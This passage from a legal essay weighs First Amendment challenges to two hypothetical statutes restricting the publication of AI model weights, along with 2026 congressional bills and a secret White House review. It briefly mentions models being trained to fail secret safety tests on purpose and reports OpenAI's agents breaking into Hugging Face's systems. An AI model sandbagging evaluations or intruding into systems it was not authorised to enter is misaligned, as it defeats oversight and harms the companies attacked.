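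Under strict scrutiny, the government must also explain why it could not use a less restrictive method. It might allow publication after independent tests or a short delay, as the Manhattan Institute proposes in its voluntary scheme. Statute A would probably fail strict scrutiny, and might fail intermediate scrutiny too, because it restricts so many harmless models. It would also cover more models as computing became cheaper and more developers passed the threshold.

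Statute B does not have to be flawless. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and explained that a law must be narrowly tailored, not "perfectly tailored". An order under Statute B would be easier to defend if it ended once someone published an equally capable model, because the order would prevent little harm after that.

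### Is it vague or overbroad?

A vague law does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. An overbroad law may be clear, but it restricts too much protected speech relative to what it can lawfully restrict. Statute A is mainly overbroad rather than vague, since a developer can count the operations in a training run, although it may be unclear how to count them for a small model trained on a larger model's answers. Statute B covers less, so its main danger is vagueness.

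"Dangerous cyber capability" would be too broad a definition because almost any good programming model has some. A rule could instead cover a model that completes a specified kind of network attack, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. The rule would also need to specify the tools and budget for each attempt, since a model may do much better with more of either. Like any clear limit, it would exclude some models that come close. The agency could not have designated Kimi K3, for example, because it completed the British government's simulated company attack only once in ten attempts.

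A clear list also goes out of date. Mark and Scher describe the usual process for writing a federal regulation, in which the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take up to 90 more days to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Open cyber models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months, so a new rule could come after the capability was already public. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but developers would get less warning of changes to the rules.

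### What if the test is secret?

The government has good reasons to keep part of its test secret. If developers saw the questions, they could train a model to fail them on purpose or refuse only those requests. A question about nuclear weapons might itself reveal a secret. President Trump's June 2026 executive order already provides for a classified benchmarking process and a threshold for "covered frontier" models, according to the law firm McDermott. The order states that it does not create a licensing regime.

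Keeping a test secret is much harder to justify once the test can block publication. A developer cannot comply with a standard it has never seen, and a judge cannot easily tell whether the agency treated two companies alike. The editors of The Progressive had a similar problem in 1979, because they could not read some of the evidence that their lawyers could.

Congress could partly solve this problem by making the capabilities, passing scores and test conditions public while the agency kept the exact questions secret. If the agency sued, the developer's lawyers and an independent expert, all with security clearances, could check the questions and the results. The judge could also order an unclassified summary for the developer. Federal criminal courts already use summaries of classified evidence under the Classified Information Procedures Act, and Congress could write a similar procedure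 for Statute B.

This would not work if the standard itself were secret. If the agency could announce only that a model had crossed a classified limit, Statute B would lose the clear standards that make it easier to defend than Statute A.

A public test can still be a bad one. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Anthropic's Mythos was probably the best model at finding bugs, but he called existing security evaluations "not fantastic". Under Statute B, the agency has to prove its case, so that uncertainty should count against it.

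### Does the law require a guilty state of mind?

Statute A makes publication a crime but does not require proof that the publisher knew the weights were secret or dangerous. A large developer would know how much computation it had used to train a model, but a website that hosts thousands of models might not know the figure for each one, and a student who shared a file with a friend would not know it either.

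The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proving that he knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction because a bookseller who faced that risk would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well. Website operators who feared prosecution under Statute A might likewise remove any model whose training history they could not verify. Congress could fix this by punishing only people who knew a model was above the threshold, but the law's other faults would remain.

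Statute B need not require a guilty state of mind for an injunction, since an injunction stops future conduct and does not punish anyone. For criminal penalties, the court's order gives the developer notice, and a prosecutor can prove that the developer published anyway. Someone else who finds a copy online should be guilty only if they knew about the order and the law clearly covered them.

A developer could also be punished for defying an order under Statute B, even if the order was wrong. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against civil rights marchers who had defied an injunction, and refused to let them argue in their defense that the injunction was unconstitutional. A developer facing a wrong order would therefore need a quick appeal.

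### Research papers and demonstrated harm

Both statutes cover only weights. Mark and Scher also consider a law that would classify AI research, which they think would face a harder test. Scientists use papers and training code to share ideas, so these are much more clearly speech than weights are. Classifying a paper does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it, as the Pentagon Papers case showed. The government would have to ask a court for an order, and Mark and Scher expect the court to apply the Stewart test.

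They think the government would lose without hard evidence. The bomb's destructive power was already proven, but as of 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The government can now cite this incident, rather than rely on theory or simulation, to argue that AI can attack a real company's computers. A judge would probably accept that preventing such attacks is an important interest.

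But the break-in was far less destructive than a nuclear explosion, and it involved OpenAI's own agents rather than a model that a stranger had downloaded, so it is limited evidence of what would happen if a developer published a particular set of weights. It is even weaker evidence about a research paper, because someone would still have to use the paper to train a model. Similarly, in the Progressive case, the bomb's power was proven but the article's effect was uncertain.

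The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model did less to fill that gap. Officials considered the model dangerous enough to cut off, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter disputing that it was uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A judge would have faced conflicting experts, much as Judge Warren did. The events of 2026 therefore strengthen the case for a narrow order against a particular cyber model under Statute B. They give little support to Statute A, which covers a model whether or not it can attack anything, or to a general law on research.

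### Should Congress add the safeguards anyway?

The Supreme Court may not decide for years whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher similarly recommend that policymakers assume a high level of protection to avoid litigation later.

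This is sensible because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Congress passed Statute A and courts then held that weights were speech, the government could lose its main power over dangerous releases in the middle of an emergency. If Congress instead passed Statute B and weights turned out not to be speech, the government would have met deadlines and fought lawsuits that the Constitution did not require.

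Those deadlines could still do harm, because an overworked agency might fail to test a model in time and nobody can recall weights after their release. Congress could let a judge grant one short extension if the agency showed that it had found signs of a listed capability. The extension should not be automatic, since that would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

The safeguards would have practical value even if weights were not speech. In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two of its models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic privately committed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council complains that the next company has no clear guidance, and wants Congress to create a public process that would also bind later administrations.

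Some critics think no process can make a ban acceptable. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models. After the Fable 5 order, AI policy writer Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using the most advanced AI is protected expression. His post is quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

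Their case is strongest when the government fears what people will learn. Americans can generally read library books on chemistry, computer security and germs without asking permission. If a model combines that knowledge and explains it well, a ban on the weights lets officials decide how much help the public may have in understanding lawful information. Officials and a few approved companies could keep using the model, but the public could not easily check whether it was as dangerous as claimed. A fair hearing would not change any of this, so on this view Statute B is still censorship.

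That is a serious objection to Statute B's rule on biological information, and a good reason to require strong evidence before blocking such a model. It is less convincing for a model that can break into a hospital's computers by itself, because nobody learns anything from the attack and the hospital has not agreed to take part. The objection also goes too far if it means that the government must allow every publication, however certain the harm, since even Justice Brennan allowed for a narrow exception in 1971.

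CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, made a more limited objection, warning against broad rules for open models based on speculative risks. It called for better research into the risks these models add beyond those of closed models and the internet. Statute B could meet that objection if the agency had to prove what risk a release would add, but Statute A could not, because nobody examines the model before it becomes secret.

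### The Senate draft and the House shutdown bill

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that was closer to Statute B than to Statute A. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

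As Reuters described it, the draft differs from Statute B in that the government could apparently block the model first and leave the developer to sue. That resembles the Maryland system in *Freedman*, where the cinema owner had to go to court after the censors rejected a film. If weights are speech, the senators could make the bill much safer from a First Amendment challenge by requiring the government to sue and setting deadlines for both the agency and the judge. They had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the power would cover open-weight releases or only a company's own service.

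In July a House bill proposed a power to shut down or restrict risky AI models. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the "unprecedented" cyber incident involving OpenAI. A shutdown order could work well for a model on a company's servers. It would do little about weights that people had already downloaded, so the power would have to apply before publication to be useful against open models. The power would then raise the same First Amendment problems as Statute B, and more if officials could act without a judge.

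### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, relied mainly on disclosure and audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill covered companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The auditing rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

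The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition specifies how large the harm must be, but not how probable beyond "foreseeable". That would be a serious flaw in a law that blocked publication, because almost any capable model creates some foreseeable risk, but it matters less in a law about reporting and audits.

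A disclosure law avoids most of the prior-restraint problem because the developer can publish once it has made the required disclosures. It can still raise a First Amendment issue because it forces a company to speak. Courts tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than requirements to express a view on a controversial subject, and a safety plan contains some of both.

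The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which they and others introduced on 23 July. It would require risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organizations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The duties would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

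Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This suggests the bill includes some emergency power. If so, limiting the power to imminent catastrophes would make it easier to defend under the Stewart test, but officials could rarely use it before a release. Fathom's proposal would move the bill closer to Statute B and increase the First Amendment risk.

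Another House proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would, like Statute B, decide which models to cover by their capabilities, an approach thezvi calls tricky but "in theory great". A reporting law can tolerate some mistakes about which models to include, because a developer covered by mistake only has to file a report, whereas the same mistake under Statute B could keep a model from the public.

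### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in the elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, Republican John Thune will no longer lead the Senate majority, and Ted Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Both were running the Senate talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Any bill not enacted by then will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

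| Proposal | What it would control | Power to stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Yes, for certain unsafe models | Its Republican negotiators lose control of the Senate in January |
| House shutdown bill | Risky AI models | Shutdown or restriction | Expires in January unless it becomes law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large developers of the most powerful models | Mainly disclosure and audits | Split into separate bills |
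| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Possibly in an emergency | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Voluntary White House review | Advanced models that are not openly released | None by law | In operation, with its terms secret |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest path into the new Congress. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. A group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Democrats have not agreed on how to organize their work on AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel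 because it would reduce their influence.

### The voluntary review

The White House went ahead without Congress and says it finished the framework for President Trump's voluntary review of new models on 1 August. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models that developers do not release openly, which leaves out open-weight models.

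The government has not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies are taking part. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors abuses of government power, requested this information under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal offices for it on 1 September. The group claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim is hard to verify while the terms are secret, and developers can legally decline to take part.

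A voluntary system can still violate the First Amendment if officials use threats to make people comply. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and told them it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterward. The Supreme Court treated this as informal censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials cannot suppress speech by threatening private companies.

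A developer could compare the June order against Anthropic with the police officer's visit. It would have to show that the government threatened it over speech, not just that it felt pressured or wanted to please officials. The framework's secrecy makes such a threat harder to prove. The companies with the best evidence may be the least willing to sue, because they will need the government's goodwill when they release their next model.
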